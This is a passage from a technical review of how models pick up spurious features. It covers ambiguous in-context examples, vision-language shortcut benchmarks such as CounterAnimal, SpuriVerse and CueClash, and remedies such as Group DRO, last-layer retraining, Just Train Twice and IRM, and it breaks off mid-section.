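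Neither size nor human feedback alone was enough to produce this result. Without feedback training, davinci, with 175 billion parameters, did worse than curie, which has 6.7 billion. Feedback training made curie worse and davinci much better. The smaller models had learned to answer only X or Y by the end of the examples, so trouble with the format doesn't explain their poor results. Perhaps a model must be able to recognise both features before training can teach it to choose between them. But OpenAI did not disclose the sizes of the feedback-trained models or all of their training data, so the models may have differed in other ways too.

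Tamkin and colleagues suspected that the feedback data had included ambiguous instructions followed by examples, which would reward a model for using the examples to settle the ambiguity. To test this, they fine-tuned davinci on 272 prompts from four of the AmbiBench tasks and evaluated it on the other two. It caught up with text-davinci-002 and did better over the first eight examples. In a control experiment, they used the same kinds of prompts but varied only one feature in each, so the model never had to choose between features. This brought no improvement.

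The control is good evidence that practice with ambiguity caused the gain. It is weaker evidence about why text-davinci-002 did well, because that model's training data are not public. The new tasks also had the same format as the practice tasks, with two features and short template sentences, while a user's request may have many more possible readings.

Tamkin and colleagues also tested a more realistic case, in which text-davinci-002 was prompted to write commands that create online storage for employees. Both examples in the prompt had Japanese names and placed the storage in Japan. When a new employee's name was not Japanese, the model sometimes chose a region outside Japan, and did so far more often for white American names than for Indian or Greek ones. It almost always chose the right region after the prompt included one more example, with a name of the same origin as the new employee's,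 showing that the name should not affect the region. A user might not notice the wrong region in a long command.

### Hindsight neglect

The Inverse Scaling Prize was a public contest to find tasks on which larger language models do worse. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the 11 winning tasks, including hindsight neglect. Each prompt in this task has ten examples in which someone takes a bet, and the question is whether taking it was the right decision. The intended feature is the bet's expected value, its average result if someone took it many times. In all ten examples, good bets won and bad bets lost, so the outcome predicts the label as well as expected value does.

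The final question is a conflict example. In one version, David has a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of winning $5, and happens to win. The expected value is

0.94 × (−50) + 0.06 × 5 = −46.70

so taking the bet was a mistake. A model that follows the outcome will say it was the right decision.

Small models answered this kind of question about as well as chance. In many model families, accuracy fell below chance when training used more than about 10²² arithmetic operations, because larger models picked up the pattern in the outcomes and applied it consistently. *Emergent inabilities?* (2023) tested eight sizes of Pythia, an open model family, at eight points in training, and found that accuracy on the task fell as models got larger and as they were trained for longer.

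The decline reversed in some later models. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) found that on six of the 11 prize tasks, performance fell and then rose again as Google's PaLM models grew. Hindsight neglect showed this pattern strongly. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), GPT-4 did well on this task.

*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* suggests that each Inverse Scaling Prize task contains an easier distractor task. The smallest models can do neither task, medium-sized models do only the distractor, and the largest can do the real task. In the hindsight neglect task, the distractor only requires checking whether the person won the bet, while the real task requires multiplying and adding to find the bet's expected value.

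This explains why ability matters, but not why a model that can do both tasks would choose the intended one, since both fit all ten examples. The wording of the question probably helps. People normally judge a decision by what the person making it knew at the time, and human annotators agreed with the intended answers in every case the organisers checked. So the prompt as a whole is less ambiguous than the examples. Scale may not fully explain GPT-4's success, because McKenzie and colleagues could not establish whether the tested version had been trained with human feedback.

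Language models can pick up accidental patterns as inconspicuous as text length. In *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases*, Schoch and Ji (2025) chose examples so that one label had long texts and the other short ones. The models they tested, which had up to 8 billion parameters, became less accurate on texts whose length did not match the examples for their label. The effect generally appeared at around eight examples and usually grew with more. On one dataset, an average difference of about three words between the classes was enough to produce it. Larger models were not consistently more or less affected.

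In the film and restaurant reviews, by contrast, GPT-3 almost never followed length without help. The task may explain the difference. Schoch and Ji saw the bias on HANS and on a set of deceptively similar sentence pairs, both designed to be difficult. A model may rely less on an accidental cue when it already does the task well.

### Do current models still follow misleading examples?

In *Hindsight neglect*'s prompts the accidental pattern was at least consistent with the truth in every example.

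In *When Context Misleads*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a harder case, in which the examples follow a false rule. A prompt might contain several falling times calculated as if heavy objects fell faster, followed by a question about how long a heavy object would really take to fall. The prompt contains only indirect clues that the rule is false, such as a remark that it is somebody's personal theory.

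The test has 3,500 questions from seven subjects, including physics, history and statistics. Its main score is

reality rate = R / (R + C)

where R is the number of answers that match the facts and C the number that follow the false rule. Of six leading models from 2026, only GPT-5.6 Sol scored above half, with 55.1%. Kimi K3 scored 44.8% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 13.6%.

The examples influenced the models more than the statement of the false rule did. In Qwen3, a family of open models, removing the examples raised the reality rate by an average of 29.8 percentage points, while removing the statement raised it by 7.5. The larger models were better at working out a rule from examples but no better at judging whether it applied. From the 0.6-billion-parameter model to the 14-billion-parameter model, accuracy on an ordinary test of in-context learning rose from 44.9% to 72.3%, while the reality rate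 fell from 27.6% to 24.1%.

Some of these errors may be reasonable readings of an unclear request. Someone who supplies several consistent examples often wants the model to continue the pattern, even in a fictional world. The test therefore measures how well models use clues about the user's purpose and resist false information.

Training can improve that judgement. Li and colleagues trained models on matched prompts in which the demonstrated rule applied to only some of the questions. This raised the reality rate by an average of 9.2 points across four models and also raised scores on ordinary in-context learning. Two earlier methods, which train models to follow examples more closely, could lower the rate by up to 15 points.

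### Pictures with two possible answers

Vision-language models accept pictures as well as text, so a prompt can contain labelled pictures. In *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting*, Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues (2026) made pictures whose features point to different objects. In one set, a photograph of one object has the name of another written across it. They asked the models which of 16 options best described each picture and recorded which feature the answer matched.

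Without further guidance, four models chose the photographed object over the written word between 56.7% and 93.4% of the time, compared with 67.5% for people. The researchers then tried to direct the models to each feature in turn, either by describing the feature in the question, such as by asking about the left half of the picture, or by giving five solved examples whose answers all followed that feature.

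A high score for one feature doesn't prove that the examples worked, because the model may have preferred that feature anyway. For two features A and B, a better measure is the change in how often the model chooses A:

control = (share choosing A when directed to A) − (share choosing A when directed to B)

It is 100 points if the model always follows the guidance and 0 if the guidance has no effect. The table gives the range across the four models, calculated from the published scores.

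| Conflict | Control by instructions | Control by five examples |
|---|---|---|
| Left or right object | about 100 | 3 to 10 |
| Top or bottom object | about 100 | 0 to 13 |
| Photographed object or written word | 95 to 98 | 1 to 19 |
| Foreground or background object | 8 to 44 | about 0 |
| Coarse shapes or fine detail | 15 to 23 | 0 to 2 |

Examples sometimes changed a model's answers a great deal, but in the same way regardless of which rule the examples followed. Gemma-4-E4B chose the bottom object 51.1% of the time without examples. This rose to 95.4% both when the examples followed the bottom object and when they followed the top object.

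Some instructions had little effect, including those about which colour channel to follow. To find out why, Gavrikov and colleagues trained simple classifiers to identify each object from the models' internal activity. The classifiers were 96 to 99% accurate for objects on the left, right, top and bottom, but at most 86% accurate for foreground and background and 49% for the colour channels. An instruction to use a feature can't help much if the model has little usable information about it.

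That does not explain why examples failed for the written word, which the models could read and would follow when told to. The researchers gave each model the same kind of examples and asked it to state the rule behind the answers. For the written word, the models named the right rule in 74 to 100% of their explanations. But they chose the word only 3 to 39% of the time when answering a new question.

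The comparison has two weaknesses. The request for an explanation revealed that a single consistent rule existed, which made the rule easier to find. When answering, the models had to give one letter without writing out any reasoning first. Gavrikov and colleagues did not test whether a model that first wrote down the rule would then follow it.

### Three failures that look alike

A model may give an unwanted answer because the examples in its prompt fit more than one rule, because it missed the rule even though the examples were enough to determine it, or because it could state the rule but not apply it. The answer alone doesn't show which of these happened.

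If the examples in a prompt fit more than one rule, no learner can be sure from them alone which rule was intended. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, studied an extreme case, in which all eight examples had the same label, such as "cat", and the new input described a dog. The rule "always answer cat" fits all eight examples. Six small models (up to 8 billion parameters) without instruction training gave the right answer at most 12% of the time. When one of the eight labels was "dog", the largest model got 42% right. Fixing this kind of failure takes more information, which could come from a better example, an instruction or the user's answer to a question from the model.

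In other cases the examples all but settle the rule, and the model still gets it wrong. Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, asked models to work out an unknown operation, such as addition, from up to eight examples, one of which followed a different operation. If one example in ten is normally wrong, seven examples against one favour the majority rule by about 500,000 to 1 (9⁶ to 1). Yet across two tasks and four models, a single bad example lowered accuracy by an average of 16 percentage points, and by as much as 58. When the bad example turned a right answer into a wrong one, the wrong answer usually followed that example's operation, in 81% of cases for one model.

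With punctuation, text-davinci-002 made the opposite mistake, and its answers hardly changed when eight of the 16 examples were conflict examples. The same examples changed davinci's answers more, but it still followed sentiment most of the time. The models' initial preferences may explain part of the difference. Both versions of GPT-3 strongly favoured sentiment, whereas a model has little reason to prefer one arbitrary operation to another. But the models and tasks also differ, and nobody has varied only the strength of the initial preference.

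A model can also find a rule that fits but is more complicated than necessary. In *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?*, Sun and Saparov (2025) gave models facts about invented categories and asked for hypotheses to explain some observations. In a real-world version of the task, a model might propose that rats are mammals and that squirrels are mammals, when "all rodents are mammals" would cover both. Models including GPT-5.4 usually found the simplest explanation in easy cases, but in harder ones they often gave more complicated hypotheses that still explained every observation. Networks' preference for simple rules in training therefore doesn't guarantee that a language model will propose the simplest rule when asked for one.

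The written-word experiment is the clearest case of a model that can state a rule without applying it, but models can also apply a rule without being able to state it. After 20 AmbiBench examples, Tamkin and colleagues asked text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 to name the withheld category. Both models labelled the sentences well but often failed to name the category, except when it was a religious leader or a proper noun. Asking a model which rule it is using is therefore an unreliable substitute for testing it on conflict examples.

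## Do larger models and broader pretraining remove the problem?

Larger models with broader training make fewer mistakes on both conflict examples and ordinary examples. The gap between the two error rates shrinks in some studies but not in others, and it remains large in several leading models from 2026.

Scale should help for two reasons. A dataset of billions of web images includes cows on beaches, so the background no longer predicts the label perfectly. A pretrained network may also represent the intended feature clearly before anyone adapts it to a task, as DINOv2 did with the birds in Waterbirds.

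Some correlations, however, appear across the whole web. Most photographs of polar bears show snow, and collecting ten times as many would not change that proportion. Larger models can also pick up patterns that smaller ones miss, as they did in the hindsight neglect task, where they judged bets by their outcomes.

The image-and-text model CLIP provides some of the best evidence that broad training helps. It can classify a picture without further training by comparing it with a caption for each possible label. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) reports a worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds of 72.9% for a CLIP model with a ResNet-50 and 83.6% for one with a larger vision transformer. The ResNet-50 that Sagawa and colleagues trained on Waterbirds in the usual way reached 60.0%.

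CLIP's robustness does not seem to come only from training on images similar to the test images. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) removed the training images most similar to several standard distribution-shift test sets, and the retrained models lost little accuracy. *From What to How* (2025) found that larger CLIP models were consistently better at distinguishing pictures of a class from pictures that only shared its spurious features.

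### What can pretraining change?

Pretraining helps less when people then fine-tune the model on biased data. Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, proved why for logistic regression, a linear classifier trained with cross-entropy. If gradient descent starts from weights w_init, it ends at

ŵ = w* + (the part of w_init perpendicular to all the training inputs)

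where w* depends only on the training data. Pretraining, which supplies w_init, can therefore affect only the directions in which the training inputs never vary.

When the training data is strictly ambiguous, pretraining determines which feature a classifier relies on. The cow-and-camel classifier described earlier has one weight for the animal and one for the background, and both features are 1 or −1. If every cow stands on grass, every camel stands on sand, and 5% of the labels are wrong, training brings the sum of the weights to ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.94, and leaves their difference at its starting value. If pretraining starts the animal weight at 3 and the background weight at 0, they end at 2.97 and −0.03, and the classifier relies on the animal. If the starting weights are reversed, it relies on the background.

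Now suppose the training set contains exceptions, but the images are of poor quality, so the animal feature matches the label 90% of the time and the background feature 95% of the time, with independent errors. The best weights are ln(0.90/0.10) = 2.20 for the animal and ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 for the background. Gradient descent reaches these weights from any starting point, so the model follows the background whenever the two features disagree.

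The theorem treats the input features as fixed, but pretraining can improve them. If it made the animal feature 99% reliable, that feature's weight would rise to 4.60, enough to outweigh the spurious feature. The theorem is therefore a poor guide when the original difficulty was recognising the intended feature.

Experiments with real networks mostly agreed with the theorem. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tinted ImageNet pictures so that the tint was correlated with the label in training but not in the test. Fine-tuned pretrained networks did hardly better on this shifted test than a network trained from scratch would with the same accuracy on unshifted data. Pretraining helped substantially when the shifted test instead showed the pictures upside down, which the fine-tuning data never did.

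A small fine-tuning set can be enough if it is free of the bias. A pretrained model fine-tuned to classify hair colour on 64 carefully chosen pictures was more robust than one fine-tuned on all of CelebA.

### CounterAnimal

A model used without fine-tuning can still use shortcuts it learned from its pretraining data. Wang, Lin and colleagues built a test for these shortcuts, called CounterAnimal, in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (2024). They collected photographs of animals from the nature website iNaturalist, labelled the backgrounds by hand, and kept 45 kinds of animal for which one CLIP model's accuracy varied by more than 5 percentage points between backgrounds. The test has 7,174 photographs of animals on the backgrounds where that model was most accurate and 5,926 on the backgrounds where it was least accurate. The model recognised 97.6% of polar bears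 on snow, for example, and 70.9% of those on grass.

The table gives results for other models, which chose among the 1,000 ImageNet categories. The last column is the error rate on unusual backgrounds divided by the error rate on usual ones. LAION and DataComp are collections of captioned web images, and the number after each name is the approximate number of images.

| Model | Training data | Usual background | Unusual background | Gap (points) | Ratio of error rates |
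|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ViT-B/16 | LAION, 2 billion | 73.2% | 53.2% | 20.0 | 1.7 |
| CLIP, ViT-L/14 (larger) | LAION, 2 billion | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 | 1.9 |
| CLIP, ViT-bigG/14 (largest) | LAION, 2 billion | 87.6% | 77.0% | 10.6 | 1.9 |
| CLIP, ViT-L/14 | LAION, 400 million | 80.9% | 63.3% | 17.6 | 1.9 |
| CLIP, ViT-L/14 | DataComp, 1 billion, filtered | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 | 1.9 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 89.1% | 81.5% | 7.7 | 1.7 |

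When trained on the same data, the largest CLIP model in the table had about half the gap of the smallest. Increasing the training set from 400 million images to 2 billion made little difference, but models trained on a filtered set of 1 billion did much better than those trained on either. Wang and colleagues conclude that larger models and better data help, but more data alone does not.

The ratio of error rates is less encouraging because it hardly changes with model size. The largest model makes about half as many errors as the smallest on both kinds of background, so much of its smaller gap may come from recognising animals better in general. However, Wang and colleagues report that larger models still do better after adjusting for accuracy on usual backgrounds.

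The ConvNeXt result doesn't show that training on ImageNet is safer, because Wang and colleagues chose the backgrounds on which a CLIP model failed, which puts other CLIP models at a disadvantage.

The photographs with unusual backgrounds may also be harder for other reasons, such as the animal's pose or distance. To check this, Rubinstein and colleagues cut out the animals and placed them on plain grey. One CLIP model's gap fell from 15.0 points to 8.5, so more than half of it remained without the original backgrounds. Another method, which marked the animal but left the background visible, reduced a 17.0-point gap only to 15.2. This is weaker evidence because the background could still have influenced the model.

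### SpuriVerse

Vision-language models can answer many kinds of questions about a picture, so nobody can list all their shortcuts in advance. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) instead looked for shortcuts in a model's mistakes. They took 11,225 questions that GPT-4o had answered incorrectly on existing benchmarks and used GPT-4o and human reviewers to pick out 194 errors that seemed to come from a spurious correlation. In one case, the model said it was raining because a person was holding an umbrella, although the sun was visible.

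For each error, they generated ten pictures with the misleading feature and ten without it. They kept the 124 cases in which at least one of three models was at least 30 points less accurate when the feature was present. The table shows accuracy on the 1,240 generated pictures with misleading features and on 1,240 ordinary questions from the same benchmarks. Random guessing would score 40.7%.

| Model | Misleading pictures | Ordinary questions | Gap (points) |
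|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 11 billion parameters | 42.6% | 73.1% | 30.5 |
| Llama 3.2, 90 billion | 38.1% | 78.2% | 40.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion | 42.8% | 79.8% | 36.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 32 billion | 42.4% | 77.6% | 35.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 23.4% | 73.6% | 50.2 |
| GPT-4o | 47.0% | 82.7% | 35.7 |
| o4-mini | 51.5% | 82.0% | 30.6 |
| o3 | 50.0% | 85.5% | 35.5 |

The larger Llama model did better on ordinary questions and worse on misleading ones. Size made almost no difference for Qwen, while GPT-4o did much better than GPT-4o mini on the misleading pictures.

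The gaps probably overstate the effect of the misleading features, because the ordinary questions are different questions rather than the same ones with the feature removed. Yang and colleagues had made pairs of pictures suited to that comparison but used them mainly to select the cases. Selection doesn't explain all of the gap, though, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet wasn't used to select the cases and still had a gap of 41.4 points.

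The training mixture had a larger effect than model size. After fine-tuning on pictures with some of the misleading features, the smaller Qwen model's accuracy on cases with other misleading features rose from 35.2% to 78.4%, but its overall performance fell by 14%. It may have learned to use the whole scene, or to avoid whatever answer the most prominent object suggests, which would be a new shortcut.

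Gavrikov and colleagues tested models on pictures whose features pointed to different objects, and found that which feature the answers matched also varied between sizes of the same model. Within the Qwen3.5 family, the share of answers that matched the photographed object rather than a word written across it ranged from 29.4% to 96.5%.

### Sentence patterns that stand in for a subject

Shaib tested whether larger language models avoid tying grammatical patterns to subject areas by fine-tuning OLMo-2 models of three sizes on facts from Wikipedia. Each type of fact used a different sequence of parts of speech, so facts about countries might follow a different pattern from facts about genres. The models then had to complete the same facts in their usual pattern or in one taken from another subject area.

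| Parameters | Usual pattern | Another subject's pattern | Gap (points) | Reworded, same subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 93% | 42% | 51 | 53% |
| 7 billion | 92% | 51% | 41 | 75% |
| 13 billion | 94% | 40% | 54 | 84% |

The larger models handled rewording within a subject much better, but the gap between patterns did not shrink. The 13-billion-parameter model scored 93% whether words in the usual pattern were replaced with synonyms or antonyms, so the change in meaning made no difference to its score. The fine-tuning data had tied each pattern to one subject without exception, so these results show how models respond to strong ambiguity but don't measure how often it occurs in ordinary training data.

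Shaib also tested existing models on instructions for judging the sentiment of tweets. When synonyms replaced some words in the instructions, GPT-4o's accuracy was 69% with patterns classed as familiar and 36% with the others. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether GPT-4o had trained on this dataset, so Shaib counted a pattern as familiar if the model had already answered correctly with it. This makes the gap harder to interpret, because a model could show one even if its errors depended on particular tweets rather than on grammar. On an entailment task, Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy barely changed, from 84% to 81%.

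### Leading models in 2026

*CueClash* (Dan, 2026) is a test that avoids some of these problems by fixing how often the shortcut works. The task is to judge whether statements about generated pictures of simple objects on a flat surface are true. One statement is that a pink cube would fit between a cylinder and a sphere. In the picture, the cube is 132 pixels wide and the gap is only 60, but the cube is closer to the camera. On the surface, the cube is 1.12 units wide and the gap is 1.85, so the cube would fit easily.

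The statements cover five relations, such as whether one object is taller than another or touches it. For each relation, a simple rule based on the flat picture is right for exactly half the statements. The table shows results at medium difficulty, with the models set to reason briefly.

| Model | Flat-picture rule is right | Flat-picture rule is wrong | Gap (points) | Gap without two problematic relations |
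|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 96% | 75% | 21.3 | 11.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 61% | 35.0 | 27.2 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 94% | 69% | 24.7 | 20.6 |

The last column leaves out "touching" and "between" because another object always hid the point of contact when the rule was wrong about touching, and the models used a looser definition of "between" than the test. The remaining gaps are substantial, especially on whether an object fits through an opening. GPT-5.5 got only 33% of those statements right when the rule was wrong, which is worse than guessing. Adjusting for difficulty, including how close each case was and how much of each object was hidden, still left gaps of 24 to 56 points for fitting through an opening.

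The models could reason about the relations themselves. When Dan gave them the objects' coordinates on the ground and an exact definition of each relation, they got 99 to 100% right, with almost no gap. They had difficulty working out the layout from the picture. When they drew a map of each scene from above, they mostly kept the order of the objects but made the scene too shallow. Claude Opus 5.5 corrected for depth about as much as people do when viewing real scenes, while GPT-5.5's maps stayed close to the flat picture.

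The problem also appeared in photographs. Objects lower in a photograph are usually closer to the camera, and the three models were 10 to 22 points less accurate when the lower object was farther away.

### Does reasoning before answering help?

Explicit reasoning reduces reliance on some shortcuts, but it doesn't remove the gap and can make the problem worse. In CueClash, more reasoning reduced Claude Opus 5.5's gap on whether objects fit from 32 points to 10, and raised GPT-5.5's accuracy on the misleading cases from 33% to 57%. But across all five relations, the gaps fell by only 5 to 10 points.

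A likely reason is that models can reason only about what they have extracted from the picture. When Dan supplied exact pixel measurements and each object's distance from the camera, the gaps on whether objects fit fell from 32–65 points to 10–20, with no increase in reasoning effort.

Yang and colleagues found that asking three models to reason step by step on SpuriVerse raised accuracy on the misleading pictures by 5.5 to 8.4 points, an improvement they described as insignificant. Telling the models to look for spurious features and ignore them raised accuracy by 15 to 23 points, but that instruction reveals that something in the picture may be misleading. The reasoning models o3 and o4-mini were only slightly more accurate than GPT-4o on these pictures.

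Longer reasoning can also introduce a shortcut. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, asked models to predict grades from several features. When they reasoned for longer, some models went from a sensible initial assumption to relying on a plausible but spurious feature. Including a few solved examples in the prompt largely corrected this, probably because the examples showed which features mattered.

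In another test, the models only had to count two objects, such as an apple and an orange, but the question also contained irrelevant statements about probability. Claude Opus 4's accuracy was nearly perfect with little reasoning but fell to about 85 to 90% with more. With five irrelevant statements, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% on its shortest answers to 30% on its longest. R1's drop is weaker evidence that longer reasoning hurts accuracy, because the model set its own reasoning length and may have written more on questions it was already likely to get wrong. The drop did not appear when Gema and colleagues set the amount of reasoning. They also found that longer reasoning did little harm on the tasks from the Inverse Scaling Prize, so a task that gets harder for larger models does not necessarily get harder with more reasoning.

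### Why average scores cannot answer the question

If a shortcut gives the right answer on a share p of a benchmark's questions, a model's average score is

average = p · A + (1 − p) · C

where A is its accuracy on those questions and C its accuracy on the conflict examples. In randomly arranged CueClash scenes, the flat-picture rules for four of the five relations were right 82 to 99% of the time. The table assumes 95%.

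| Model | A | C | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only the shortcut | 100% | 0% | 95.0% |
| Accuracy of GPT-5.5 in CueClash | 96% | 61% | 94.3% |
| Ignores the shortcut | 94% | 94% | 94.0% |

The model that ignores the shortcut has the lowest average score. A new model could also raise its score by improving on ordinary questions while getting worse on conflict examples. The larger Llama model might do this on a benchmark with few misleading pictures.

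The gap A − C is more informative, but only if the two sets of examples are equally difficult apart from the shortcut. If they aren't, a control can help estimate how much of the gap comes from the shortcut. When Rubinstein and colleagues tested a CLIP model on grey backgrounds, the gap fell from 15.0 points to 8.5, which suggests that the background accounted for about 6.5 points. This estimate is approximate because cropping also made the animals larger.

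A small gap can also mean that a model is bad at the whole task. In CueClash, Gemma 3 27B had a gap of 15.0 points, smaller than that of any of the three leading models, but its overall accuracy was 51.8%, close to guessing.

To measure the effect of scale, researchers would need to compare these matched gaps across models of different sizes trained on the same data, and across models of the same size trained on different data mixtures. CounterAnimal's selection of models comes close to this design, but its photographs are not matched. CueClash has better controls, but its leading models come from different companies and differ in far more than size.

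Matched tests can also predict failures on other data. *Shift-Reliance Alignment* (2026) measured how much vision-language models relied on misleading features by comparing edited pictures with matched controls. When selecting by this measure and selecting by ordinary error rate gave different models, the model selected by the measure made fewer errors on 27 of 29 test sets. In later tests on new images, selecting by the measure did better on two collections and tied on a third.

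A single gap for a whole model can still hide large differences between classes. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) compared 89 models and found that the effect of spurious features varied greatly from class to class. These per-class effects had an average correlation of 0.69 between pairs of models, so replacing one model with another may leave the same classes vulnerable. In CounterAnimal, the CLIP model used to choose the photographs lost 24 points on flamingos when the background changed from water to sky, and 46 points on vultures when it changed from sky to trees.

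## What extra information settles which feature was meant?

If two rules fit all the training data, a training method needs further information or an assumption to prefer one of them. Suppose two people give the same training program the same pictures of cows on grass, labelled 1, and camels on sand, labelled 2. One person wants a classifier for animals and the other wants one for landscapes. The program receives identical data, so apart from chance it produces identical classifiers, and at least one person gets the wrong one. A better program could change which person that is, but it could not satisfy both.

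Remedies therefore differ mainly in what information they add. Some add labels for the spurious feature, or guess those labels from a network's early mistakes. Others use records of where each example came from, unlabelled examples of a new kind, or answers from the person who set the task. A few add only an assumption about how networks learn.

### Labels for the spurious feature

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or Group DRO, needs to know the spurious feature of every training example. In Waterbirds, somebody has to record whether each picture shows land or water, which gives four groups of bird and background. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all the pictures. Group DRO instead minimises the average loss in whichever group is doing worst:

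minimise over θ: max over groups g of (1/n_g) · Σ loss(θ; x, y)

where θ stands for the network's weights, n_g is the number of training examples in group g, and the sum runs over those examples.

Suppose one classifier uses only the background, while another recognises birds but gets 10% of every group wrong. The background classifier has the lower average error, 5% against 10%, but its error in the worst group is 100%, so Group DRO favours the bird classifier.

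Group DRO makes less difference when a network can memorise its training set. Sagawa and colleagues' networks fitted every training picture, so the loss was close to zero in all four groups and there was little difference between them to reduce. On CelebA, Group DRO then had no effect on worst-group accuracy. It worked much better when they kept the network from fitting the data perfectly. The table shows worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds.

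| Training | Ordinary objective | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Strong penalty on large weights | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Stopped early | 6.7% | 86.0% |

The same restrictions that help Group DRO hurt ordinary training. When a network cannot fit every picture, the average loss rises least if the network fails on the smallest group.

Group DRO protects only the groups that somebody has listed. Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026) prove in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* that any population with two or more groups has at least one group whose omission from the list leads to one of two outcomes. Either ordinary training already achieves the best possible score on the incomplete objective, or some solution with the best score does worse on the omitted group than ordinary training does. The theorem doesn't establish how often this causes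 harm. In their experiments with online comments labelled for toxicity, Group DRO still reached a worst-group accuracy of 63 to 67% across all identities when the list covered only one identity, such as Muslims, compared with 48% for ordinary training.

### Retraining only the last layer

Another method needs group labels for only a small set of examples. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) first train a network on the biased data in the ordinary way. They then replace its last layer, which turns the network's internal features into an answer, with a new one fitted on a set in which every group is equally common. On Waterbirds, where they took this set from the validation pictures, worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, slightly above the 91.4% they list for Group DRO. Average accuracy fell from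 98.1% to 94.2% because the network relied less on the background, which is a useful clue in ordinary pictures.

The cow-and-camel classifier shows why balanced data change the last layer. Its best weight for a feature that matches the label in a fraction p of the examples is ln(p/(1 − p)). In a balanced set, the background matches the label half the time, so its weight falls from 2.94 to 0, while the weight of the animal feature stays at 2.20.

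Retraining the last layer can work only if the network has learned the intended feature, even if it doesn't rely on it. The Waterbirds networks had learned to recognise birds. Those trained without any exceptions got only 38.4% right in the worst group, but 94% when the researchers replaced the test backgrounds with plain grey. But these networks had already trained on ImageNet, so they may have learned to recognise birds there rather than from the biased pictures.

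Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks from scratch on pictures with a handwritten digit (the spurious feature) above a second image (the intended feature). When the digit matched the label in every training picture, the networks scored 0% in the worst group. A new last layer trained on balanced data could still recover the intended feature well if the second image was another digit or a piece of clothing, but not if it was a photograph of a car or truck. Lowering the correlation to 99% made the vehicles recoverable, so a few exceptions in the original training set can matter even when the last layer is retrained on balanced data.

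Networks also sometimes discard important attributes towards the last layer, as Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) point out in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*. They fitted the new classifier to features selected from all the layers, which improved worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks.

Some preferences depend on earlier layers as well as the last one. When Kirichenko and colleagues retrained only the last layer of an ImageNet network on pictures repainted in random styles, its shape-bias score rose from 21.4% to 34.0%, far short of the 81% that a network reaches when all its layers are trained on such pictures.

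### Guessing the groups from early mistakes

*Just Train Twice* introduces a method of the same name that replaces the group labels with a guess. It trains a first network for a limited time and collects the training examples that this network gets wrong, called the error set E. It then trains a second network from the beginning, giving those examples extra weight:

minimise λ · Σ loss over E + Σ loss over all other examples

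where λ is how many times each example in E counts. The assumption is that the first network learns the shortcut before the intended feature, so that its mistakes are mostly exceptions to the shortcut.

On Waterbirds this was only partly true. The error set included 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, which made up 19.1% of the set but only 1.2% of the training data. These figures imply that the set held about 257 pictures, of which about 118 were exceptions, either waterbirds on land or landbirds on water. Another 136 or so were waterbirds on water, which the background rule would have classified correctly. The first network probably missed them because waterbirds are the rarer class. Removing the waterbirds on water from the error set lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%, so part of the method's success comes from correcting the imbalance between the classes.

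The extra weight also weakens the spurious correlation. For example, if each picture in the error set counted 50 times, the share of training examples with matching bird and background would fall from 95% to about 65%.

The full method reached 86.7% accuracy on the worst group, compared with 72.6% for ordinary training in the same study. But the researchers used group labels in the validation set to choose the settings, including how long to train the first network. When they instead chose the settings with the best average accuracy, worst-group accuracy was 62.5%. Just 119 labelled validation pictures were enough to reach 86.9%, but half that number gave only 76.0%.

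Gourabathina and colleagues repeated the comparison without any group labels. Just Train Twice then reached 71.2% on Waterbirds, hardly better than ordinary training at 69.1%, and did worse than ordinary training on CelebA (48.3% against 57.6%).

Their own method, MARLA, did much better under the same conditions, with 90.1% on Waterbirds. It finds the directions in which internal features vary most among held-out examples to whose correct label the network assigns a low probability, and corrects the network's output only along those directions. The held-out data must still include examples of the failure, and the network must already represent the intended feature. The validation set may also have helped. Kirichenko and colleagues note that methods in this field generally tune their settings on validation sets with many minority examples. Even the plain class labels in such a set provide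 information that the training set largely lacks.

Just Train Twice, like similar methods, treats whatever a network learns first as the shortcut, so it can backfire when the intended feature is easier to learn. Wrongly labelled examples also tend to end up in the error set. If the shortcut holds for every training example, the first network has no exceptions to find.

### Comparing several environments

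Researchers usually shuffle data from different sources together, which discards potentially useful information. Suppose cows stand on grass in 80% of the pictures from one country and 90% of those from another. This variation suggests that grass is not part of what makes an animal a cow. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) proposes keeping the sources separate, as different "environments", and learning only relationships that are the same in all of them.

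Their method, IRM, looks for a representation Φ, which turns an input into features, and a classifier w that uses those features. The same w must be the best possible classifier in every environment:

minimise over Φ and w: Σ_e R_e(w ∘ Φ)

subject to: for every environment e, no other classifier w′ has a lower R_e(w′ ∘ Φ)

where R_e is the average loss in environment e. This is hard to solve because every condition contains a minimisation of its own. The practical version, IRMv1, uses a penalty instead:

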